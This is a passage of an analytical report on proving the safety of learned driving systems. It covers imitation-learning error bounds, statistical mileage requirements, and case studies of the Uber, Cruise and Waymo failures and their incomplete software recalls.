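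The benefit depends on whether an expert could recover from the learner's mistakes. Let u be the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The total extra loss over T steps is then at most uTε, where ε is now the error rate on the situations the learner itself reaches. If u is 5 and ε is 0.1%, the limit is 0.25 for 50 steps and 0.5 for 100, so it grows in proportion to the number of steps. If a robot drops a glass, no expert can undo the mistake, and u can be as large as the number of steps left. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that in the worst case DAgger does no better than plain copying.

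Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Mario Bros. and a handwriting benchmark, where it outperformed earlier methods. Crashes in a game do no harm, but a team training a system to drive a real car needs a safe way to let it make mistakes, such as keeping the expert in control part of the time, which DAgger allows.

### How many miles would prove a car safe?

If a system has never failed, the team still needs to know how bad its true failure rate could be. With a failure rate of p per trial, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

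(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = −3.0, so p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and describes how drug-safety specialists use it for side effects that never appeared in trials. If a warehouse robot handles 10,000 items without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 0.03%. At six million items a day, that still allows up to 1,800 daily failures.

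*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles that driverless cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

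The 95% confidence level means that a fleet with a higher death rate than human drivers would have at most a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. Even a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance, so it would fail the test 95% of the time. To have an 80% chance of passing, the cars would need to be about 13 times as safe as human drivers.

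Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated the miles needed when some failures occur. Their results for deaths, injuries and crashes, all at 95% confidence, were:

| What the test must show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, with no failures during the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
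| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below that of human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the formula requires (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that the estimates in the billions rely on a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The approximation is reasonable with 96 deaths, and the 275 million figure does not use it.

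A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a safety engineers' mailing list, raised a more practical objection, asking why the calculation assumes only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day for 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years and 275 million miles in just over five months. But Kalra and Paddock were asking what a maker could prove before selling cars to the public. Testing 100,000 cars on public roads would put passengers and passers-by at risk while the maker gathered the evidence.

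The required mileage also depends on what the assessors already have good reason to believe. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) start from a single claim, such as 90% confidence that the cars are 100 times as safe as human drivers, and make the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with it. That confidence amounts to odds of 9 to 1, and the target of 95% is 19 to 1, so the road test has to multiply the odds by only 2.1. This takes 69 million miles without a death. With a prior confidence of 10%, it takes 476 million. A separate, simpler safety system that engineers can check by conventional means could justify the stronger prior belief, but the maker's optimism could not.

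### What the calculation assumes

Kalra and Paddock's calculation treats every mile as an independent trial with the same risk. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, call independence "only approximate, at best" for successive decisions by driving software, since one decision affects the next. Trials that resemble each other provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials. If 10,000 trials consist of 100 batches, and everything within a batch succeeds or fails together, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3% on the failure rate, not 0.03%. Figure's looping parcels had this problem. Deaths aren't independent either, because one crash can kill several people.

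Salako and Muhammad also examined logs that record failures without their type. A safety monitor can brake for no reason or miss a real hazard, and a log that counts both as failures doesn't show which is more common. They found that even a deliberately cautious analysis of such a log can dangerously overstate how safe the software is.

The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same, so evidence from one season or city does not transfer in full to another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) works through a case in which a car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. Adverse scenarios fell from 14% to 9% of the total, and the assessor was 90% confident that summer was no more dangerous. Even so, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replaced only about 120 summer ones. A team moving from summer to winter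 would lack that confidence and should expect its old evidence to count for less.

Software updates weaken this kind of proof the most, because makers use them to fix the failures that testing uncovers. If an update changes how the car drives, the miles driven before it are evidence about a different system. Zhao and colleagues calculated how many more miles a new version must drive if the old one has driven 69 million without a death. An assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse needs no further miles. An assessor who is 99% confident of this needs another 19 million, and one who is 80% confident needs about 170 million.

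The last figure is larger than the 69 million miles that the old version needed. Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessor began with strong direct evidence that the old version was safe, but has only a comparison to support the new one. An assessor with equally strong direct evidence for the new version could start again and need only 69 million miles. A maker therefore gains a lot from being able to show exactly what an update changed.

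Frequent software updates can make the proof impossible. RAND's imagined fleet of 100 cars covers about 22 million miles a year, or 1.8 million a month. If its maker replaces the software every month and no evidence carries over from earlier versions, the rule of three can show only that each version has fewer than about 164 failures per 100 million miles. That limit is just low enough for a comparison with the reported human crash rate of 190, but too high for one with injury or death rates. Kalra and Paddock concluded that makers cannot "drive their way to safety" and also need other methods, including simulation.

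Services built on language models can change even more often, and in more ways. According to *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026), a test result applies to the whole configuration, including the model's weights, its standing instructions, its filters and the documents it retrieves. The paper cites research showing that versions of ChatGPT only months apart behaved substantially differently. It recommends that any reliability claim specify the version, the conditions of use and the changes that would require a new assessment.

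## How have driverless cars failed in situations their makers did not foresee?

Detailed accounts of four failures between 2018 and 2025, published by investigators or the companies themselves, show how driverless cars behaved in situations new to them. Each failure had a different main cause. Uber's test car had a wrong assumption built into its design, and a Cruise taxi applied a sensible rule in the wrong situation. Two Waymo cars met a vehicle whose movement their software failed to predict. During a power cut, a single difficulty affected many Waymo cars at once. Four cases cannot show whether driverless cars crash more or less often than human drivers.

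### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian away from the crosswalk

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with an automated driving system, the hardware and software that operate a vehicle without a human driver within stated limits. The system was still under development, so an operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency.

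In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | A vehicle | No prediction |
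| 5.2 | 45 | An unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | 45 | A vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | 45 | A vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | A vehicle and an unknown object by turns | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | 45 | A bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | 45 | A bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | An unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 | A bicycle | Along the car's own lane |

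The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal based on its type. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane, and it gave unknown objects no goal. Whenever the type changed, it discarded the earlier positions. As a result, it kept treating a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object that was either standing still or about to travel along the next lane. Until the last second and a half, none of these predictions put her in the car's way.

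The software assigned pedestrians a goal only when they were near a crosswalk. It could still have predicted the woman's crossing from her movement if it had recognised her as a pedestrian, but it never did. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* attributes this failure to the lack of a crosswalk and notes that the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians.

Uber could have foreseen that people would cross at that spot. Four signs on the central strip told pedestrians not to cross, presumably because someone expected them to try. The road, the speed, the darkness and the dry weather were all within the operational design domain that Uber had set for its tests. The main cause was therefore a wrong assumption in the design, which driving on empty roads would not have exposed.

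The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact but did not brake for one second. Uber had built in this pause, called action suppression, because it feared that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but no alarm sounded when it began. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. By then hard braking could not, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown.

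Volvo's emergency braking might have provided a backup, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies told the NTSB that their radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the brakes could not rank commands from two systems.

The wrong predictions probably mattered more than the pause. Uber's software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and took at least 1.4 seconds to reach that. Under those limits, the car needed about 140 feet to stop from 45 mph, ignoring any lag in the brakes. It was 243 feet from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash, so it had room to stop if it had predicted her path by then. If it had started braking 1.2 seconds before the crash, under the same limits, it would still have hit her at more than 30 mph, compared with the actual 39 mph.

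The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash, looked up about one second before it, and took the wheel with 0.02 seconds left. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also blamed Uber's weak safety culture, including its failure to guard against operators becoming inattentive because the machine usually works. Uber recorded its operators on video but rarely checked the recordings. According to Fortune (2019), the company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash.

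Uber later removed the pause, allowed emergency braking even when a collision was unavoidable, and made the software keep an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it. It then ran the crash data through the new software and reported that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is good evidence that Uber fixed this fault, but much weaker evidence that the software would handle other situations its engineers had not foreseen, because they already knew what the test contained.

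### San Francisco, 2023: a pull-over with a person under the car

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran a driverless taxi service in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which ran her over, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with a California regulator, with parts of the engineering report blacked out. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), by a Carnegie Mellon University engineering professor who specialises in the safety of automated vehicles, combines the two reports' timelines.

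A pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk against a red signal 7.9 seconds before a driverless taxi hit her. The taxi was pulling away from a green light on the other side of the junction. Its software correctly predicted that she would be out of its lane before it arrived, so it accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still in front of it. Koopman points out that California's rules require drivers to slow down when approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

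Oncoming traffic then stopped the pedestrian in the next lane, in front of the Nissan. By 4.8 seconds before the taxi hit her, its software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. But the software checked only whether either path conflicted with the taxi's, not whether they conflicted with each other. Two seconds later, the Nissan hit her at nearly 22 mph. The taxi's cameras recorded the collision, but the software soon lost track of her and recognised her only intermittently after that.

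The pedestrian landed in the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. According to Exponent, braking the moment she landed would just have avoided the impact. The taxi sent its braking command about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. That seems fair if the comparison starts when she landed. But Koopman objects that the standard used in the review keeps changing, with the software treated as better than a person when it accelerates towards a pedestrian based on a prediction, and as no better than a person when it reacts late.

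The second movement is much harder to defend. The taxi stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and set off again a twentieth of a second later. Its collision detector had used an inaccurate record of the woman's position and classified the crash as a side impact. The software was designed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but to stop in the outermost lane after a side impact. The taxi was already in that lane, but its map labelled the lane's edge wrongly, so it drove on to find somewhere to stop.

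The car reached 7.7 mph with the woman underneath. Her body held back one of the wheels, and the software treated the difference in wheel speeds as a fault and stopped the car 8.8 seconds after the impact. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet. Her legs were visible to a side camera the whole time. Exponent acknowledged that an alert driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

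Moving a car out of traffic after a minor bump is a reasonable rule. Engineers call the intended result a minimal risk condition, which means a stable stop that lowers the risk of another crash. The software applied the rule in the wrong situation because it had the wrong position for the woman. Exponent found that the software responded in the same way to a collision with anything other than a vehicle, so recognising her as a pedestrian would not have prevented the error.

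Cruise also had remote assistants, who could respond to a driverless taxi's requests for help or suggest a path but not steer it directly. The assistants, contractors in Arizona, connected within five seconds of the impact, but the taxi was already moving again. Koopman argues that a car that may have hit a person should wait briefly for such help. He suggests that public criticism of Cruise taxis for blocking traffic may have pushed its engineers to make the cars move again quickly instead.

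### What Cruise told the regulators

At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise engineer messaged colleagues that the taxi had moved forward with the woman beneath it. According to Quinn Emanuel, more than 100 employees, including some who gave the briefings, knew about the dragging before that day's meetings with regulators and other officials. The briefers planned to play the full video and let the officials ask questions. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably prevented the officials from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. City police, fire and transport officials did see the whole video and discussed it with the company.

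Cruise showed journalists only a clip that ended before the dragging. Its first two written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, also left the dragging out. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise meant to deceive regulators, but it did not interview them. Koopman advises readers to assume that both of the reports Cruise commissioned present the company as favourably as possible, since it commissioned them to regain trust.

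California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company recalled 950 vehicles in November. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned, and that Cruise dismissed nine executives, laid off 24% of its staff and cancelled its plans to expand. Koopman thinks the poor disclosure, more than the crash, was arguably the main reason the service had to shut down. A company can recover from a fault it explains, but regulators who learn of the fault from someone else have reason to suspect that the company is withholding more.

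### Phoenix, 2023: two cars and the same pickup truck

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had a much less serious failure in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck was pulling a pickup truck that faced backwards and sat at an angle across a centre turn lane and a traffic lane. A Waymo car hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither car had passengers, and nobody was hurt.

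Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes both collisions to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks, which made the software mispredict the pickup's motion. A vehicle usually moves in the direction it points, but a pickup towed backwards at an angle does not. Waymo does not describe the predicted path, but The Hill's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving taxis crash in December* reports damage to a front left bumper, which fits a prediction that the pickup would stay clear on the car's left.

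Of the four cases, the badly towed truck comes closest to an input the system had never seen. Waymo's cars had driven more than 10 million miles without a human driver by February 2024, so this way of towing was probably very rare. But Waymo doesn't disclose whether its training data included badly towed vehicles, so the cause could also have been a wrong assumption about how vehicles move, and outsiders can't always tell the two causes apart. If the training data contains only vehicles that move in the direction they face, a model can learn to assume that all vehicles do, without any engineer writing it down.

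Both cars met nearly identical conditions, and nothing the first car recorded helped the second. A human driver arriving after the first collision might well have made the same mistake, but the next ten drivers would not all have made it. Ten cars running the same software could all make the same mistake, so the two collisions are not independent evidence.

Waymo began installing a fix nine days later and finished on 12 January. It told the police on the day of the collisions and NHTSA four days later. In February it filed a software recall, which is a formal report to NHTSA of a safety defect that the maker fixes by changing software. Fronteras Desk's *Waymo issues recall after 2 vehicles collide with same tow truck* reports that the recall was Waymo's first and covered about 444 vehicles. By the time of the filing, none of them was still running the faulty version. Waymo's prompt reporting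 contrasts sharply with Cruise's conduct two months earlier, although Waymo had far less to lose by being open.

### San Francisco, 2025: too many questions at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic signals across the city. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes Waymo cars freezing mid-ride, several of them in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

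The cars were following a correct rule. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that they treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns to cross. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes asked for a confirmation check before crossing, a precaution dating from Waymo's early days, when its fleet was smaller. The checks had worked in smaller power cuts, but this time so many requests arrived that a backlog formed, and some of the cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

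A driverless car service with enough staff for ordinary days can still run short when a single event, such as a power cut, makes many cars need help at once. Suppose that 800 cars each need help 1% of the time, for unrelated reasons, and the service sets its staffing on the assumption that this will continue. On average eight cars need help at once, and the number exceeds 16 less than 1% of the time, so 20 staff seem more than enough. If a power cut raises the share to 10%, 80 cars need help and 60 of them have to wait, even though each car could still be making good decisions 90% of the time.

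Waiting cars can then make the problem worse by blocking others. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, an internet-law centre, noted images of robotaxis stuck behind other robotaxis. Staff may have to release particular cars first to clear such a jam, which is hard if the driving system and remote assistance both treat each car as independent. Many vehicles failing together caused the problem in this case, and tests on a single car could have missed it.

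Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves. Normal service had resumed by Sunday evening, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Waymo also announced an update that tells the cars about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". It did not publish how many cars stalled, how many requests there were or how long the delays lasted, so the 7,000 successful crossings don't give a success rate.

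Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports Koopman's view that regulators should now require some proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake. This is reasonable, because an earthquake could knock out traffic signals, block roads and damage the phone networks that remote assistance needs, all within a minute.

### What the failures share and where they differ

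Broken equipment caused none of these failures, as far as the published accounts show. The NTSB found no reported sensor or system faults in the Uber car, and Exponent identified no hardware or software failure in the Cruise taxi. The cars detected the woman with the bicycle, the pedestrian in the crosswalk, the pickup and the dark signals. Their errors were in predicting what would happen next or deciding how to respond. Better sensors might have helped the Cruise taxi, because its bodywork partly hid the pedestrian from its laser sensors at the moment of impact. They probably would not have helped the other cars.

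Uber, Cruise and Waymo all had human backup when their cars failed. Uber's driver in Tempe was in the car but not watching the road. Cruise's remote staff were watching within seconds, but the car had already acted without them. During the power cut, Waymo's cars waited for remote staff, but too many needed help at once. Human backup depends on how much time and attention people have when they need to step in, so a company has to test that as well as the driving.

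The failures differ most in how someone could have found them beforehand. For Uber, a reviewer needed only to ask what the software would do about a person crossing away from a crosswalk. Cruise could have fed its collision detector a wrong position and watched how the car responded. Waymo could have simulated its whole fleet and its remote staff during a citywide power cut. The badly towed pickup was harder to anticipate from the design, and the most likely way to find that problem was through more driving or a wider range of simulated vehicles.

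Fixing one kind of failure can make another more likely. A car that always waits for a person to check the situation after an unexpected event avoids what happened to the Cruise taxi, but a large fleet of such cars may stop all over a city when an event affects the whole city. Waymo's update reduces that danger by letting cars proceed with fewer checks, which also gives people fewer chances to catch a mistake. A sensible design would treat a dark traffic signal differently from a possible collision with a person, since waiting needlessly at a junction does far less harm than moving a car with someone underneath.

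## Why did software fixes for driverless cars not always hold?

After a failure, a company can replay the recorded event and check that its new software avoids it, as Uber did after the crash in Tempe. But the company learns whether the fix works on the road only when its cars meet similar situations again. In 2025 and 2026, Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after one update and again drove into closed freeway lanes after another.

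Much of the evidence comes from Waymo's recall filings, which NHTSA publishes. The filings describe each defect, how the company found it and what it changed. The causes they give are Waymo's own account, and outsiders cannot inspect the software to check them.

### School buses: moving off too early

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a stopped bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice that opened a federal investigation on 17 October, the car stopped at first. It then steered around the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and drove away past the stop arm. NHTSA learned of the incident from a media report. Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, the agency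 thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 cases in which a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus. In one case, a student was still in the road.

Waymo gave its explanation in December, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covered 3,067 vehicles. The software already had features to stop the cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The trouble began with a software release dated 20 August, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do and reached most of the fleet in mid-September. After the change, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car could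 then move off to clear the path.

Waymo has not published how its software weighs one rule against another, but a simplified, hypothetical version shows how an old rule can become dangerous when engineers change a different part of the program. Suppose the software compares two costs and chooses the action with the lower one:

cost of waiting = 10 × (chance that the car is blocking the bus)

cost of moving = 8 × (chance that the bus is still loading)

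Suppose the software estimates a 95% chance that the bus is still loading and assigns a penalty of 8 to moving while it loads. The expected penalty for moving is then 7.6. If the software estimates a 5% chance of blocking the bus, which has a penalty of 10, the expected penalty for waiting is only 0.5, so the car waits. If a new prediction method raises that estimate to 90%, the expected penalty for waiting rises to 9 and the car drives off. The penalty of 8 was always too low, but ordinary driving would not have revealed this while the estimated chance of blocking the bus stayed small.

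In October, Waymo's engineers noticed that more of its cars were passing buses and traced the behaviour to this conflict. The company released a fix ahead of schedule and installed it on every affected car between 5 and 17 November. The new software prioritises staying stopped for a school bus over clearing its path. In the example, this is like raising the 8 to 100, so that the penalty for moving is 95 and the penalty for waiting is never more than 10.

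### Violations after the update

The Austin district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. Some may have involved cars that had not yet received the update. But CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that Waymo had received its 20th citation in Austin by 1 December, and the district complained that the citation came after the company said it had fixed the problem.

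The citations also support a fairly strong inference that the cars passed stopped school buses for more than one reason. Waymo's filing links 12 citations to the defect, all from between 25 September and 14 November. Austin alone had issued 20, so at least eight had some other cause or Waymo had failed to connect them to the defect. Atlanta schools had reported six cases since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Any that occurred before 20 August cannot have come from the software released on that date. Waymo told reporters only that the software issue "contributed to" the incidents.

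On 20 November the Austin district asked Waymo to stop operating there while students were getting on and off buses, until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused, saying that its updated cars handled stopped buses better than human drivers and pointing to its low overall rate of injury crashes. The comparison is relevant because passengers who cannot get a Waymo may travel with a driver who also passes stopped buses. But judging it requires the rate at which each group illegally passes them, which the overall crash record doesn't provide. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, NHTSA asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, a figure needed to calculate Waymo's rate. It also asked what part remote assistants played in deciding whether a car could pass one.

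An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 showed why the question about remote assistants mattered. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. Just before 8 a.m., in clear weather, a bus stopped to pick up students on a road with no central divider. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

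In the simplified example, the assistant's answer lowers the software's estimate of the chance that the bus is still loading. If that estimate falls to 1%, the expected penalty for moving is only 1, even with the new weight of 100, and the car goes whenever the estimated chance that it is blocking the bus is above 10%. Changing the weights can't correct a wrong answer from a person. The November repair may therefore have worked as intended that morning, since the car did stop and wait. This is an inference, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Its account also doesn't explain why the assistant got the answer wrong.

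If a car has stopped because it detected signs that a bus may be loading, and a remote assistant disagrees, the software could check with a second assistant before moving, which would add a short wait. Five human drivers also passed the same bus that morning. That gives some support to Waymo's comparison with human drivers, but a single bus stop can't establish a rate.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether an earlier recall had fixed the defect. It covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the remedy was fully in place. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

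Both statements can be true, but neither shows whether the November update worked. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the update. If the later violations occurred mostly between mid-November and March, they had roughly twice as long to accumulate, so they could outnumber the earlier ones even if the weekly rate had fallen by nearly half. The majority that NHTSA cites shows that the update did not end the problem, but the update may still have reduced the rate of violations.

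Waymo's claim is good evidence of improvement by the spring of 2026. Its cars had collected 20 citations in Austin in less than four months, so several months of school traffic without any would be very unlikely if nothing had changed. But a citation requires someone to record the violation and act on it. Waymo found the earliest event it attributes to the defect, on 22 September, through its own monitoring, and that event never led to a citation. A count of all the times its cars passed a stopped bus, cited or not, would be more convincing. It would also help to know what Waymo changed around March, because that may explain more of the improvement than the recall does. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that NHTSA will also look for the causes of the later incidents.

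### Road works: two causes and a second recall

Waymo opened freeway service in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned road works, one on the 11th and five on the 19th. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) explains that Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them.

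On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure and into lanes where road works were under way. A passenger, Elliot Slade, described a similar ride that month in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. He said his car sped up past construction signs and flashing lights, and police chased it. It eventually left the highway for a residential neighbourhood.

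Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on a recall in June. According to the filing, the software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone "and/or" gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The filing doesn't specify how many of the seven cars each cause affected, and the two causes need different repairs. Better recognition helps a car that missed the cones, but not one that detected them and drove between them to avoid something else.

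The June update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them a higher priority, and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. Slowing down can limit the harm even when the other two fixes fail. Waymo also improved its handling of planned works and gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered a zone. It began installing the software on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and finished the installation by 29 June.

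In the autumn, Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a car-news site's summary of the second freeway filing, 26E086, reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another tried to pass highway patrol cars on Interstate 280 during a traffic break, in which police slow or hold back all traffic behind them.

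On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department noted that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action. Waymo then suspended freeway trips in all its cities but kept running on ordinary streets. On 19 November it filed the second recall. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company was still working on a remedy and knew of no collisions or injuries from these events.

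The number of incidents had hardly fallen. The June filing lists 13 in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and AutoSpies counts 11 in the 40 days to 9 November. By the autumn Waymo had expanded its freeway service to Miami and Austin, so the rate per mile may have improved, but the company has not published the freeway mileage needed to check this.

### Flooded roads and a hidden police officer

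Waymo first responded to flooding by changing where and when its cars could drive. On 20 April 2026, an empty car in San Antonio, Texas, reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove in. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that the flood swept the car into a creek.

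The same day, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain of all 3,791 affected vehicles, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep them away from conditions with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. The cars' response to deep water did not change. In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo that it still had to describe a final remedy.

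On 20 May, a month after San Antonio, Waymo cars got stuck in flash floods in Atlanta. A newspaper videographer's ride, normally 20 minutes, took two and a half hours. Waymo said the flooding began before any flash-flood advisory, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). The restriction evidently relied at least partly on warnings, so it could not keep cars away from a flood that came before one. Waymo suspended service in six southern cities and promised further safeguards.

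On 18 November a storm led Waymo to suspend service in San Francisco too. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams. Stopping in the street is less dangerous than driving into deep water, but a stopped car can still block an ambulance.

Waymo's other November recall concerned officers who direct traffic by hand. AutoSpies describes a collision on 8 May at a junction where an officer had signalled a Waymo car to stop. The car stopped, but passing traffic then hid the officer from view, and the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. A human driver would normally remember the signal and wait for another one. Waymo's software may have lost the instruction much as Uber's lost the pedestrian's earlier positions in Tempe, but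 that is a guess. The company finished installing its update on 6 November, too recently to tell whether the fix will hold.

### Why a repair can miss

Two of the explanations are documented. Waymo's filings describe conflicts over which rule took priority in both the school-bus and freeway failures, and the NTSB documented the remote assistant's wrong answer. The other explanations are inferences from the order of events, because the filings do not explain why violations continued after the repairs.

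One explanation is that engineers fit a repair too closely to the failures they have seen. The Phoenix cars drove past signs on closed ramps into planned roadworks, and a natural response is to give the cars better information about planned closures. The Bay Area cars had a different problem a month later, when they drove between cones into a closed lane. The June update dealt with cones and construction zones, but in the autumn one car failed at a rolling police block, which need not involve cones or roadworks. The Burlingame incident fits this explanation less well, because it involved an active construction closure on a Bay Area freeway, which is very close to what the June update was meant to handle. In that case the repair may have been too weak.

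The engineers also had fewer distinct examples than recorded events. The 13 freeway events in the June filing fall on only three dates, and cars that fail on the same day in the same area have probably met the same closure. A software fix can therefore pass a test on all 13 recordings even if it handles only three or four layouts.

Road testing before a release is unlikely to show whether a rare failure has been fixed. Waymo linked 12 citations to the school-bus defect over seven weeks in which its fleet drove about 14 million miles, or roughly one citation for every 1.2 million miles. The company found the defect in October and began installing the correction on 5 November. A small group of test cars could not have encountered enough stopped buses in that time to confirm the repair, so Waymo probably relied on simulation and replayed drives. The filing mentions only "successful validation".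 Once the whole fleet had the update, evidence would have accumulated within weeks, but the public would have been exposed to any remaining defect in the meantime.

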